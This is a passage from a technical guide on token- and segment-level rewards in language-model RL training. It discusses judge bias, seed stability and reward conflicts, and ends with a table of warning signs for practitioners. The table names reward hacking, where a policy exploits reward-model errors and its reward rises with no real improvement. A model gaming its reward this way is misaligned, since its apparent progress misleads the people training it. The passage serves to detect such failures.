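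RM-Gemma-7B is also a poor independent judge, because the reward came from RM-Gemma-2B, a smaller model in the same series. GPT-4o-mini doesn't have this problem, and Chen and colleagues report further support from judges based on Qwen models. The main win rates have no length correction.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on stability, which they measured over three seeds. Training with token rewards alone was less stable early on, especially at high learning rates. But the paper is inconsistent about how far the policies drifted from the starting model. The full method drifted furthest in the plotted runs, while token rewards alone led to more drift in the summary over three seeds. The plotted runs may have been unrepresentative, which is another reason to rely on several seeds.

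Gemma-2-9B appears to be the largest policy in any published comparison of this kind on general text. A larger model might gain less from dense rewards if its value model better identifies which words led to a late reward.

### Warning signs during training

A rising reward doesn't guarantee a better policy, and some failures are easy to see in the responses long before they show up in benchmark scores. For example, Yin and colleagues illustrated their reward models with a text from PPO training that repeated sentences about earthquakes. Saving a few dozen responses to the same prompts at every checkpoint makes such failures easy to find.

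Conflicts between rewards can be harder to see, because the system may improve at one task while getting worse overall. *ACE-SQL* (2026) describes a system in which one part selects columns from a database and another writes the query. A reward that gave partial credit improved column selection by 0.8 points, compared with 2.7 for a reward that gave credit only for an exact match. The partial-credit reward also made the complete system 1.5 points worse than after supervised training. The paper attributes this to larger and more frequent updates from partial credit, which dominated the training of both parts. Segment rewards can cause the same problem when one reward model gives a reward after every clause and another gives only one per response.

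The table lists signs to look for, with a likely cause and a check for each.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get longer while the average reward per segment stays flat | The average segment earns a positive reward, so adding segments pays | Plot total reward, reward per segment and length together; compare answers of similar length |
| Answers become very short | Most segments earn a negative reward, or the reward model was trained only on complete responses | Cut finished answers after the first sentence and see whether the total reward rises |
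| Sentences repeat | The reward model gives a positive reward to a copy | Append a copy of the last sentence to good answers; the total reward should fall |
| Greetings and introductions disappear | The normalizer makes ordinary openings negative | Average the normalized reward of first segments, which should be near zero; count openings before and after training |
| One reward rises as others fall | It pays more often or varies more than the others | Plot each reward separately; repeat a short run with its weight halved |
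| The reward rises but an unrelated judge sees no improvement | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Have people compare answers from early and late checkpoints |
| Shuffled segment rewards work just as well | The rewards don't identify the right segments | Compare rewards with human-marked errors in the same responses |
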